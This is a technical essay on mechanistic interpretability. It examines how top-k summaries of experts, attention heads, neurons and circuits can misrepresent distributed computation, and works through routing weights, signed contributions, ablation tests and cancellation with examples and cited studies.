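# Do top-k summaries misrepresent distributed computation in neural networks?

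## What a top-k summary reports and what it leaves out

A top-k summary explains a neural network's output by listing only the k highest-ranked parts that contributed to it. When k = 1, it lists only the top-ranked part, the argmax. The omitted parts are called the tail. Such summaries are common in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, because a language model makes each prediction by adding together the outputs of thousands of parts, too many for a person to read through. How badly a summary misrepresents the network depends on what the tail contributes to the output.

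A layer might have 64 small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token (a word or a piece of one) and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. Suppose that for one token the router gives expert 12 a weight of 0.21 and the other seven 0.17, 0.14, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.07. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds up the eight results. Describing this token as "handled by expert 12" correctly names the expert with the largest weight but leaves out the other seven, which together have 79% of the weight.

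*MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025) presents a library for building mixture-of-experts models out of existing ones. Its viewer gives a top-1 summary by colouring each token according to its dominant expert. The viewer averages each expert's routing weight over the layers and over the three matrix multiplications inside each layer, then uses the colour of the expert with the highest average. The demonstration model has three experts, two of them active per token, so a token can take an expert's colour when that expert has barely more than a third of the weight. A second panel shows the percentages for every expert, including those the colour leaves out.

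Which expert wins also depends on how the layers are combined. The introduction to the same paper says the colour goes to the expert with the most votes across layers, which can give a different result from averaging. If expert A leads expert B by 0.55 to 0.45 in two layers, and in a third B gets 0.9 and A gets 0, then A wins by two votes to one, but B has the higher average, 0.60 to 0.37. Averaging over layers at least makes sense in MixtureKit, where each expert comes from the same source model at every layer (one trained on Arabic script, for example), but in a model trained from scratch, expert 12 in one layer is unrelated to expert 12 in the next.

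The habit is older than this viewer. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) coloured sample texts by each token's first-choice expert, although the model runs two experts on every token and sums their outputs. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives single experts one-line labels, such as "Tokens within legal case citations and academic journal abbreviations".

### The network as a sum

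Experts are one case of something more general. A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. It starts as a vector that encodes the token, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, writes the step through one layer, leaving aside some rescaling, as

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)} + \text{FFN}^{(l)}$$

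where Attn is the output of the attention block and FFN that of the feed-forward block.

Both added terms are themselves sums. The attention block adds up the outputs of its attention heads. Each head gives every earlier position in the text a weight and outputs the weighted sum of what it copies from them. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has 12 heads in each of 12 layers. The feed-forward block adds up the outputs of its neurons. Each neuron computes a number $a_u$ from the stream and writes $a_u c_u$, where $c_u$ is a fixed vector. Oskin's main model copies the GPT-2 small architecture and has 3,072 neurons per layer, or 36,864 in all. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the one feed-forward block with many parallel ones and sums the outputs of those that run, each multiplied by its routing weight. A component is any such part whose output the network adds to others.

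Researchers have also made their own components. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, plus an error term for whatever it fails to reproduce. These directions are called features, and researchers hope that each stands for one concept. The popular TopK version allows at most k features to be active at once, which *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares directly to a router picking k experts per token. Oskin avoids features because, unlike heads and neurons, they belong to the explainer's model of the network under study rather than to the network itself.

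Some models no longer use a plain running sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes *attention residuals*, which give each layer a weighted sum of all earlier layers' outputs, with weights that differ from one receiving layer to the next. The amount that layer 5 adds to the input of layer 20 therefore differs from the amount it adds to the input of layer 30. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists attention residuals among the parts of Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026.

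After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix to produce one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, measured in nats. A token whose logit is one nat higher than another's is about 2.718 times as probable. The margin is the predicted token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens.

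*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The logit of "Mary" exceeded that of "John" by 3.56 nats on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

### Two places where the cut can fall

*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes an open model whose router runs 8 of 64 experts in each layer for each token. The other 56 compute nothing for that token and add exactly zero, so a summary that lists all eight with their outputs loses nothing about what the layer produced. An explainer who writes only "handled by expert 12" leaves out seven experts that did run, which can give a false account of the computation.

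Current models truncate more heavily. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports using 16 of 896 routed experts per token, and the Kimi K3 model card lists two shared experts in addition. Raschka explains in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that a shared expert is active for every token. The router never has to choose it, so a list of the router's choices will miss it. Attention can work in a similar way. In 24 of the 93 layers of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Kimi K3's November successor, a learned indexer selects up to 2,048 token positions for each query, and Raschka notes that those layers attend only to the selected positions.

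An expert that adds nothing to the output can still affect it. OLMoE's router turns all 64 experts' scores into probabilities, then discards 56 of them. A high score for the ninth-ranked expert therefore lowers the weights of the eight that run, which shrinks their outputs. Mixtral selects the top two experts before scaling their weights to add up to one, which removes this influence. So a complete list of active experts accounts for what an OLMoE layer wrote, but it doesn't fully explain how the weights were set.

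When an explanation method leaves out parts of a computation, its output can at least show where. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs, which chart how features linearly affect one another on a single input. Tracing every feature back to its causes takes too much computation, so the method stops at a set budget and replaces the untraced features with "truncation-error" nodes that preserve their combined contribution. Separate error nodes hold what the feature model fails to capture. Readers can therefore tell whether a gap in the graph comes from too small a budget or too weak a feature model.

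### Weight, contribution and effect

A top-k summary can rank components by at least three quantities. A component's weight is the coefficient the network assigns to it, such as a routing or attention weight. Its contribution is the signed amount it adds to a chosen output, such as a logit or a margin. Its effect is the change in behaviour when an experimenter removes or replaces it and reruns the network.

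The three differ in the following invented case. Components A, B and C write to the residual stream, and two later components, D and E, read from it. The margin is 3.2 nats. E contributes 0.9 nats of that, but only when C's output is present. D contributes nothing on a normal run, but contributes 1.0 nats if B is missing. Removing one component doesn't change the weights of the other two.

| Component | Weight | Nats per unit of weight | Contribution | Margin after removal | Effect of removal |
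|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | −1.5 |

A has the largest weight, B the largest contribution and C the largest effect. Three top-1 summaries of this network could therefore each name a different component and all be correct, because each ranks a different quantity. The contributions, together with E's 0.9, add up to the margin. The three effects add up to a loss of 2.2 nats, but there's no reason to expect that total to match any other quantity.

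A position's contribution to the attention output depends on both its weight and the vector that the weight multiplies. An appendix to *EntmaxKV* (2026) calculates the error from dropping low-weight positions and scaling up the remaining weights. In its worst case, two positions have vectors of equal length B pointing in opposite directions. If their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, for example, dropping the second position moves the output by 0.2B. If the vectors were identical, dropping that position would not change the output, even though it would still hold 10% of the weight.

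Similar cases occur in trained models. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that attend to the correct name and copy it to the output, which they called Name Movers. For these heads, attention weight is a good guide to what they write: the correlation between attention to a name and the amount written in that name's direction was above 0.81. But two other heads, the Negative Name Movers, also attend to names and write *against* them. From an attention map alone, a reader would wrongly conclude that these heads promote the names. A head's direct contribution can also differ from the effect of removing it. The Name Movers are the largest direct source of the correct answer, yet removing all of them at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated (self-repair), as D does in the invented case.

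A component's contribution can also differ from its effect when no repair occurs. A component might add 1.0 to the margin directly and cause a later one to subtract 0.9, leaving a total effect of 0.1. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify this near-cancellation of direct and indirect effects as one reason fast approximate methods miss important components.

Terms in the literature are inconsistent enough to cause mistakes. Kramár and colleagues define a component's "contribution" as the absolute value of the effect that replacing it has on behaviour. Chamma and colleagues use "contribution" for an averaged routing weight. Two papers that report the top contributors may therefore have measured different things.

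### How to test a list

Switching a component off means replacing its output with another value, called the reference value. One option is zero, which Wang and colleagues argue against because it is arbitrary and because later components may rely on the missing component's average output as a constant offset. They also found that using zero gave noisy results. Instead, they used the component's average output over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. A third option is the component's output on another single input.

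Whether a group of components appears important can depend on how it is ablated. In a LessWrong post on evaluating circuits, Niels and Iván describe a group that outputs the same non-zero value on every input for the task. Setting that value to zero is likely to wreck the result, but replacing it with the group's output on another of these inputs changes nothing, because the value is the same.

Once a reference value has been chosen, there are two basic experiments. A removal test, or ablation, switches off chosen components and measures what is lost, while a keep-only test switches off all the other components and measures what remains. For a top-k summary, keeping only the listed components means removing the tail, so the keep-only test most directly tests whether the tail mattered.

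Wang and colleagues used both on what they called a circuit, a subset of components and connections meant to explain one behaviour. Their circuit contained 26 attention heads, which is 18% of GPT-2 small's 144 heads or, by the count they prefer, 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position. They also introduced the three criteria that later circuit work has adopted. Below, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F(X) is the average logit difference that remains when an experimenter switches off everything outside X.

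- **Faithfulness** asks that the circuit perform about as well as the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. Theirs came to 0.46 against a full value of 3.56, which they restate as the circuit reaching 87% of the model's performance. Later work mostly uses the percentage form.
- **Completeness** asks that the circuit keep matching the model under further damage. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small, where the backslash means "without".
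- **Minimality** asks that every component v in the circuit earn its place. For each v there should be some subset K of the rest of the circuit such that removing v on top of K makes a large difference, |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|.

The 87% needs qualifying because Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads and left every feed-forward block on. The model could not do the task with all the feed-forward blocks after the first switched off.

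Completeness is a separate criterion because a faithful circuit can still leave out mechanisms the model uses. If a model has two identical mechanisms in parallel, either of which is enough for the right answer, a list that names only one passes the keep-only test perfectly but omits half of what the model does. Removing the listed mechanism from both the circuit and the model reveals the omission, because the circuit has nothing left while the model still gets the right answer. In practice, researchers test only a sample of the subsets K, since the number of subsets doubles with each added component and nobody can check them all.

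The formulas for faithfulness, completeness and minimality don't always capture the ideas behind them. Niels and Iván describe a network in which component A does the whole task and two others always output −1 and +1, which cancel. The three together are faithful and complete, and they count as minimal because removing either member of the cancelling pair alone changes the sum. A by itself also passes all three criteria. Minimality tests components one at a time, so a list can pass even when it is longer than it needs to be.

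### What short lists have going for them

The simplest argument for a top-k summary is that people have to read the explanation. Oskin notes that a common way of counting gives between 3,000 and 200,000 components behind a single prediction, and comments that "A number that size is not an explanation of anything." A ranking also helps researchers decide which components to test first. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing each one requires a separate run of the model, so a ranking that takes little compute is worth having even if it describes the whole computation poorly.

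The other argument is that the mechanism itself may be small, in which case a short list is accurate. Kramár and colleagues say that case studies of complex behaviours have found sparse subgraphs behind them. In tests of 115 predictions on Oskin's main model, eight components at the predicting position were enough to produce the same token when all other neurons and attention channels there were set to zero. Eight random components never were. This is good evidence that some short lists pick out something real, but it shows only that those components are sufficient, and the example of the parallel mechanisms shows how much a sufficient set can omit.

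How sparse a computation looks also depends on the unit being counted. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports that, in one three-layer network, half of the output comes from close to 10% of the neurons in a layer, about 1% of the edges (the connections between neurons), or less than 0.1% of the paths from input to output. The network has more than a billion paths, so "less than 0.1%" could still mean hundreds of thousands of them. The top paths are also hard to find from the top neurons or edges. A search that followed the strongest edges layer by layer had to go through about 100 times as many paths as requested before it found the top ones, and a search that followed the strongest neurons needed about 100 times as many as that.

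## What the arithmetic of weighted sums implies

Some of what a top-k list loses follows from arithmetic alone. Start with weights that are never negative and add up to one, sorted from largest to smallest as $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$. The tail share is the fraction of the total outside the list, $\tau = \sum_{i>k} p_i$. The n90 is the number of components, counted from the top, that it takes to reach 90% of the total. The effective number of components is

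$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

which equals n when all n weights are equal and 1 when a single component has all the weight. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament.

Two layers can look identical in a top-1 summary and differ on these measures:

| Weights | Tail share, k = 1 | Tail share, k = 2 | n90 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
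| 0.40 and five of 0.12 | 60% | 48% | 6 | 4.3 |
| 0.40, 0.39, 0.21 | 60% | 21% | 3 | 2.8 |

In both layers the top component has a weight of 0.40. In the three-component layer the second component is only 0.01 behind, so a tiny change in the input could change which one ranks first. The top component in the six-component layer has a much larger lead, but the other 60% of the weight is split among more components. The argmax can therefore be more stable in a layer where the computation is more spread out. For the token in the previous section that went to eight experts, with a top weight of 0.21, the effective number is 7.1, close to an even split.

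The effective number has more than one definition. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, uses $e^H$, where $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ is the entropy of the weights. This version gives small weights more influence and comes to 5.1 and 2.9 for the two layers in the table.

### How fast the weights fall

For large n, the tail's share of the total depends mostly on how quickly the weights shrink with rank. Suppose a layer has 1,000 components with weights proportional to 1/rank, so the second has half the weight of the first. The top 10 then have 39% of the total, n90 is 473 and the effective number is 34. If the weights are proportional to 1/rank² instead, the top 10 have 94%, n90 is 6 and the effective number is 2.5. In both cases the first component has at least twice the weight of the second, so a bar chart of the top few would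 make a top-k summary look adequate.

Network size also matters when the decay is slow. With a million components falling as 1/rank, the share of the top 10 drops to 20%, while under 1/rank² it stays at 94%. A list length that worked on a small model may be far too short for a large one, and checking the decay would show whether it is.

Attention weights come from a softmax, so a modest gap in scores becomes a large ratio of weights. Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, derive a guarantee from the gap Δ between the last score kept and the first one dropped:

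$$\tau \le \frac{1}{1 + \frac{k}{n-k}\,e^{\Delta}}$$

Their example keeps 32 of 10,000 positions. For this bound to guarantee a tail share below 0.01%, the gap must be about 15, so the last position kept must have more than three million times the weight of the next one. The bound requires such a large gap because it allows for the worst case, in which all 9,968 dropped positions have as much weight as that next one.

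If the scores instead follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the same theory implies that reaching 90% of the weight typically takes about 61% of positions when σ is 1, 24% when σ is 2 and 4% when σ is 3. But the real attention scores that Tzachristas and colleagues examined in BERT, an older language model, had heavier tails than a bell curve.

The error in the output also depends on the vectors that the weights multiply, as in the earlier example with two positions. Write $\mu_{\text{head}}$ for the weighted average of the vectors that the listed positions supply and $\mu_{\text{tail}}$ for the same average over the tail. The full output is $(1-\tau)\mu_{\text{head}} + \tau\mu_{\text{tail}}$. Dropping the tail and scaling the remaining weights back up to one leaves $\mu_{\text{head}}$. The difference is exactly

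$$\tau\,(\mu_{\text{tail}} - \mu_{\text{head}})$$

If no vector is longer than C, this error can't exceed 2Cτ, so a small tail share guarantees a small error in that layer's output, relative to C. When the tail share is large, the error can be large or small. The guarantee covers only that layer's output, and a small error there can still matter if later layers amplify it or if two tokens are nearly tied.

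### Contributions that cancel

Weights can't be negative, but contributions can. Suppose six components contribute +1.2, +0.7, +0.5, +0.4, −0.5 and −0.3 nats to the margin, which is therefore 2.0. A list of the top two accounts for 1.9 nats. What share that represents depends on the total:

| Total | Nats | Share of the top two | n90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net (signs kept) | 2.0 | 95% | 2 |
| Positive terms only | 2.8 | 68% | 4 |
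| Absolute values | 3.6 | 53% | 5 |

All three percentages are correct, so someone can use the same six numbers to report 95% in support of a short list or 53% against it. The gap can be very large in trained models. On Oskin's main model, the median n90 rises from 53 components with the net total to 23,971 with the absolute total.

Halving the negative terms to −0.25 and −0.15, as might happen on a slightly different input, raises the margin from 2.0 to 2.4, which multiplies the odds of the predicted token against its rival by about 1.5. Doubling the original negative terms instead cuts the margin to 1.2, and the top two contributions then equal 158% of the margin. Multiplying the original negative terms by 3.5 reduces the margin to zero. The two-item list accounts for 95% of the original margin, but a reader who had only that list would predict no change in any of these cases, because it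 omits the terms that varied.

Oskin favours the net total, arguing that most of the opposing mass is a by-product of carrying and organising information in the residual stream rather than a rival answer. An arithmetic argument also supports the net total, since regrouping the parts can change the absolute total but not the net one. If an explainer treats the +0.5 and −0.5 components as one unit, that unit contributes zero and the absolute total falls from 3.6 to 2.6, though nothing in the network has changed. Counts based on absolute values therefore depend partly on how finely the explainer divides the network.

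Dividing by the net total doesn't give proper shares, because the results can exceed 100% and grow without bound as the margin approaches zero. The effective number also fails on these shares. For example, contributions of +5 and −4 have signed shares of 5 and −4, for which the formula gives 0.02 components. The formula makes sense only for absolute values or for the positive terms alone. The net total is suited to explaining what adds up to the margin, but explaining what could change the margin also requires the cancelling terms.

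### When the tail cannot change the answer

A list may fail to account for the margin and still account for which token wins. Let $d_{i,r}$ be what component i adds to the predicted token's logit minus what it adds to the logit of a rival r. The margin over that rival splits into two parts,

$$M_r = L_r + T_r$$

where $L_r$ sums the listed components, together with any constant offset, and $T_r$ sums the tail. Suppose the list alone puts the predicted token ahead of every rival, and that for every rival the tail's sum is smaller in size than this lead, $|T_r| < L_r$. Then $M_r$ must be positive for every r, and the same token wins with the tail or without it. Even reversing the sign of the whole tail would not change the winner. What counts is the tail's sum, so ten thousand omitted components may each be sizeable as long as they nearly cancel.

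The condition has to hold against every rival token, including those that were never close. Suppose the full network scores token A 2.0 nats above B and 2.5 above C. The list alone puts A 1.9 above B but 0.2 below C, and the tail adds 2.7 to A's margin over C. The list accounts for 95% of A's margin over B, the strongest rival, but on its own it would produce C.

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, apply this test to image classifiers at the last layer, where the sum is linear. They sort the features by how much each adds to the predicted class, then add them one at a time to the scores of all classes until the predicted class ranks first. The resulting lists had a median length of three features for ViT-B/16, one for ResNet-50, four for ConvNeXt-Base and seven for Swin-T. These lists are strikingly short, but the stopping rule is lenient. Any lead is enough, even if the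 next feature might add more to another class and erase it. The lists also leave out features that were often active. For one class in ViT-B/16, a feature passed its activation threshold on 78.1% of images but made the list on only 10.0%.

A stricter test is whether the answer would stay the same whatever values the unlisted inputs took. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) shows how to find the shortest list that passes this test for models that add up a score for each input. The method computes each input's swing, which is how far the total would fall if that input took its least favourable value. It then lists inputs from the largest swing down until the remaining swings add up to less than the current lead.

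In their example, a model predicts a listener's age group from whether the person likes each of four radio stations. It predicts "young" with a lead of 2.56. Each station's swing is the most that changing its value could lower the total, and the four swings are 6.43, 5.90, 0.00 and 2.49. Listing the first two stations is enough to guarantee the prediction, because the other two could lower the total by at most 2.49, which is less than the lead. But this list omits the strongest evidence against the prediction. The third station contributes −2.83, which is larger in size than the whole lead, and its swing is zero because it already has its least favourable value.

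*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) relaxes this kind of guarantee, requiring only that the answer hold with a chosen probability when the unlisted inputs are random. Picking inputs greedily by a signed score still works if the inputs are uniformly distributed. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) adapts the greedy method to linear classifiers that may decline to answer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends such guarantees to nonlinear networks, using verification software to certify that a circuit agrees with the full model over a continuous range of inputs or of replacement values. Its experiments are on vision models.

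For a language model, the condition $|T_r| < L_r$ applies only if the rest of the computation is frozen. This includes the final rescaling, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If dropping the tail halves that size, every margin doubles. In a model without bias terms, like Oskin's, this changes the size of the lead but not the winner. The condition also assumes that the listed components would write the same outputs without the tail, which is false if they read from it. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 components and reran the model, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the drop calculated by adding up their contributions. A list that meets the condition may therefore fail a keep-only test, or the reverse.

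### AND, OR and additive combinations

If components combine in a plain sum, removing one costs exactly what it contributed, and a ranking by removal matches a ranking by contribution. Nonlinear steps break this link. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, illustrate it with a toy network in which two heads, A and B, feed a third unit. Each head outputs 1, except that B outputs 1.5 in the additive case. The unit receives the sum x and applies one of three functions, built from ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero:

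| Combination | Function | Both on | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the additive case, the two removal effects, 1.0 and 1.5, add up to the full output. Under AND, removing either head eliminates the whole output, so each head gets full credit and the effects add up to 200% of the output. Under OR, removing either head alone has no effect. A ranking by single removals therefore puts both OR heads at the bottom, and a top-k list omits them, although removing both eliminates the whole output. More precise measurement would not help, because the individual effects are zero.

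Averaging each head's effect over the order of removal gives scores that add up to the correct total but don't distinguish AND from OR. Under AND, removing either head first lowers the output by 1, and removing the other then has no effect. Under OR, the first removal has no effect and the second lowers the output by 1. Each head therefore averages 0.5 in both cases.

Chen and colleagues separate AND, OR and additive connections by running the test in both directions. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces one activation at a time with its value on an altered input, which finds AND partners but misses OR partners. Denoising starts from the altered input and restores normal activations one at a time. Restoring either OR partner brings the output back, so denoising finds both, but restoring a single AND partner does nothing. Connections that only noising finds are classified as AND,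 those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as additive. This takes roughly twice the computation of a normal search, whereas testing every combination of N parts would take up to $2^N$ runs.

They then tried this on GPT-2 small, using the task of working out which person received the drink. In a sample of pairs of connections feeding the same component, they compared how much influence on the output remained, measured as a divergence between probability distributions:

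| Type of pair | Both kept | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |

A connection counts as OR only if noising it alone had little effect, so the sorting procedure partly builds in the single-removal results. The loss from removing both connections is more informative, because it shows that connections with almost no individual effect can matter a good deal in pairs. OR partners nearly always came from heads with the same function, which suggests that they act as backups, while AND partners tended to have different functions. Additive connections had the largest influence overall, so addition is still a fair first approximation for much of the circuit.

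How much a search misses depends on its method. Gradient-based ranking scores each connection with all the others switched on, and in the analysis by Chen and colleagues it finds no OR partners. Greedy search leaves each removed connection off while testing the next, so the last remaining OR partner becomes essential and the search keeps it. Which partner remains depends on the order of the search. Methods that learn which connections to mask also tend to keep only one partner, and which one they keep depends on the starting values.

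The omissions affected results on the name task. Removing the top 100 connections from a gradient-based noising ranking left the model with 74% accuracy, while removing 100 chosen by noising and denoising together left it with 51%. *Navigating by Old Maps* later adopts the same three-way split and names the circuits by the direction of the test, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other forms of logic exist.

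 *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) is about what happens to such maps of a model when developers train it further.

The choice of scoring formula also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared two attribution methods, which estimate each component's effect without removing it. The two methods' lists for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while one method's lists for two different tasks shared 56%. A top-k list from such a method can therefore reflect the method more than the task.

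### Averages and single cases

Researchers often average scores over many prompts before ranking, and the average can be concentrated even if the weight is spread out on some prompts. Suppose one component has all the weight on 90 of 100 prompts, and on the other ten the weight is split evenly among ten components, including that one. Its average weight is 0.91, so n90 is 1 and the effective number is 1.2. But on those ten prompts, a list naming only that component leaves out 90% of the weight.

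When contributions are signed, averaging them across prompts can misrepresent every prompt. Suppose A contributes +1 on each of two prompts, B contributes +0.8 on the first and −0.8 on the second, and C does the opposite. B and C each average zero, so A accounts for the whole average margin, but on each prompt A makes up only 38% of the sum of absolute contributions.

Some methods for combining prompts would remove B and C by design. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) discards features that move in different directions on different phrasings of the same fact. It pools the remaining features' scores with either a breadth formula, which favors features that recur across phrasings, or a peak formula, which favors features that respond strongly to any one phrasing. A feature scoring 1 on all four phrasings gets a pooled score of 1 under both formulas, while a feature scoring 3, 0, 0, 0 gets 0.19 under the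 breadth formula and 1.5 under the peak formula.

The same cancellation can happen across token positions within a single prompt. *DifFRACT* therefore searches for features at each position separately and sums their signed effects only afterwards. Summing first would make the search miss any feature whose effects at different positions cancelled.

The reverse error is to infer from a spread-out average that each case is spread out. If ten prompts each rely on a different single expert, every prompt has an effective number of 1, but their average has an effective number of 10. With non-negative weights, the average's effective number can't be lower than that of the most concentrated case, and is usually higher.

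Siddiky's counts for Mixtral show the pattern, with routing much broader over a prompt than for any single token. The model has 32 layers of eight experts, or 256 layer–expert pairs, and Siddiky measured how often the router chose each one. When the frequencies are averaged over ten harmless prompts, 209 pairs cover 90% of the selections, and over ten harmful ones, 208 do. Within individual prompts, the mean was lower, at about 186 pairs for harmless prompts and 189 for harmful ones. Each prompt's frequencies are themselves averaged over its tokens. For one token, the router picks just two experts per layer, or 64 pairs in all, and 58 of those cover 90% of the selections.

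Circuits also vary between examples. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* built a circuit for each example from the top 10% of components, then measured how much of it also appeared in a consensus circuit for the task. When the consensus included components found in at least half of the examples, the median overlap was 88.6% under one attribution method and 78.4% under the other. When it included only components found in every example's circuit, the mean overlap under the first method was 38.5%. Individual neurons recurred far less than larger components, so a consensus list of heads and layers may describe most examples reasonably well, but a list of neurons probably won't.

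*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that circuits built from averaged scores can match the model well overall but poorly on particular samples, and that the mismatch still fluctuated greatly when the search treated each sample separately. In one case the error score was 0.267 with 31 connections and rose to around 80 as the circuit grew. The paper attributes such extreme values to the way the score is normalised, since the circuit's logits were not wildly different from the model's. Per-case percentages should therefore be reported with the raw differences, because a small denominator can make an explanation look as if it failed.

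## Exact accounting of single predictions

For a single prediction, an explainer can calculate exactly what the omitted components add up to. If the final rescaling is held at its value for that input, a logit is a sum with one term for every component that wrote to the residual stream. Oskin computed this sum for 18 language models. The results partly support short lists, but also show that such lists can easily mislead.

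### One logit as a sum of 46,080 terms

Oskin's main model has 36,864 neurons, each of which multiplies a fixed vector by a number it computes. An attention head can be split up in the same way. Each of the model's 144 heads outputs 64 numbers, called channels, and each number multiplies a fixed vector of its own. That makes 9,216 channels and 46,080 components in total. The contribution of component u to the logit of token t is

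$$\kappa_u = a_u \left\langle c_u,\; \gamma \odot \frac{U_t - \bar{U}}{\rho} \right\rangle$$

Here $a_u$ is the number the component computed on this input, and $c_u$ is its fixed vector. $U_t$ is the output matrix's vector for token t, and $\bar{U}$ is the average of those vectors over the whole vocabulary. In the final rescaling, $\gamma$ is a learned multiplier for each coordinate and $\rho$ is the size of the final residual stream. The angle brackets denote a dot product. If a neuron computes 1.5 and the dot product is 0.2, it contributes 0.3 nats. Subtracting $\bar{U}$ removes any effect that raises every token's logit equally.

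All 46,080 terms sum to the net total, N. The token's own embedding also reaches the output without passing through any component, and Oskin accounts for that share separately.

Such sums work well in practice. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) adds up direct contributions in models that pick up a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. The sums differ from the models' actual margins by less than 0.05 nats on average in both Qwen and SmolLM3. In SmolLM3, eight heads account for half of the direct swing in the answer, and 45 account for 80%. In Qwen, the counts are 14 and 46. A top-8 list would therefore cover half of the direct swing in SmolLM3 and less than half in Qwen.

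The formula also shows why a list needs to keep the sign of $a_u$. People often label a neuron by the tokens its fixed vector promotes, but if $a_u$ is negative, the neuron suppresses those tokens. This almost never happens among the components behind GPT-2's predictions. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama-3.2 1B, which use a different type of feed-forward block, Oskin found that nearly half of the components behind a prediction had negative values. When Oskin amplified these negative components, labels that ignored the sign matched the effect only 4% to 11% of the time. Labels that included the sign matched 96% or 97% of the time across all tested components.

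### Why the count can be 53 or 23,971

Oskin's main counts come from 115 predictions in which the model gave its top token a probability of at least 0.3. The median prediction needed 53 components (about 0.1% of those in the model) to reach 90% of the net total, 11,974 (about 26%) to reach 90% of the positive total and 23,971 (about 52%) to reach 90% of the absolute total. The three counts use the same components and contributions and differ only in the denominator.

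The gap is so wide because most contributions cancel. On this model, the negative contributions add up to about 20 times the net total at the median, and the median across all 18 models is seven times. If a prediction has a net total of 10 nats and a ratio of 20, its negative contributions add up to −200 nats and its positive ones to +210. When the contributions are added in order from the largest positive one down, the running total passes 9 nats after about 53 components. It would then climb to 210 before the negative contributions brought it back to 10.

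So the tail nets to just 1 nat because of where the count stopped. A running total on its way to 210 will pass 9.9 soon after it passes 9, whatever the rest of the tail contains. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% therefore lengthens the list by only 16% to 25%. Oskin takes this as a sign that there is little left to add, but it isn't evidence of that. The figure of 53 shows how few of the largest contributions are enough to match the logit in size. It doesn't show that the other 46,027 components are individually small, or that they would still cancel on another input.

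The count also depends on what is treated as one component. Treating each attention head as one component, instead of 64 channels, cuts the median count from 53 to 24 and raises attention's share of the list from 27% to 45%. Channels in the same head can cancel each other, and counting by head hides this cancellation.

Oskin found that the more confident the model is, the fewer components it takes to reach 90%, so a count taken only from predictions above 0.3 is a poor guide to uncertain ones. Retraining the same model also changes the count. Across the five training runs that reached normal quality, which differed only in random starting point and data order, the median ranged from 45 to 107.

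Very short lists can be a warning sign. In one of those five runs, four attention channels in layer 1 wrote almost the same large values at every position, whatever the text. These values dominated the sum, so one or two components seemed to account for a prediction. When Oskin subtracted each component's average output, the count rose to 94. Another run failed to train properly and produced the worst model in the study. Its count was exactly 1, so a top-1 summary would have appeared to explain its predictions fully.

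### Thirteen to break an answer and eight to rebuild it

Matching the logit in size is only arithmetic, so Oskin also removed components and reran the model. When components were removed from the top of the contribution ranking, the answer changed after a median of 13 removals. Removing the same number of random components changed the answer at most 5% of the time. But the median covers only 73% of predictions. On the rest, the answer never changed, even after every component on the 90% list had been removed in order. On 11% to 28% of predictions, depending on the model, removing more of the ranked components restored an answer that removing fewer had changed.

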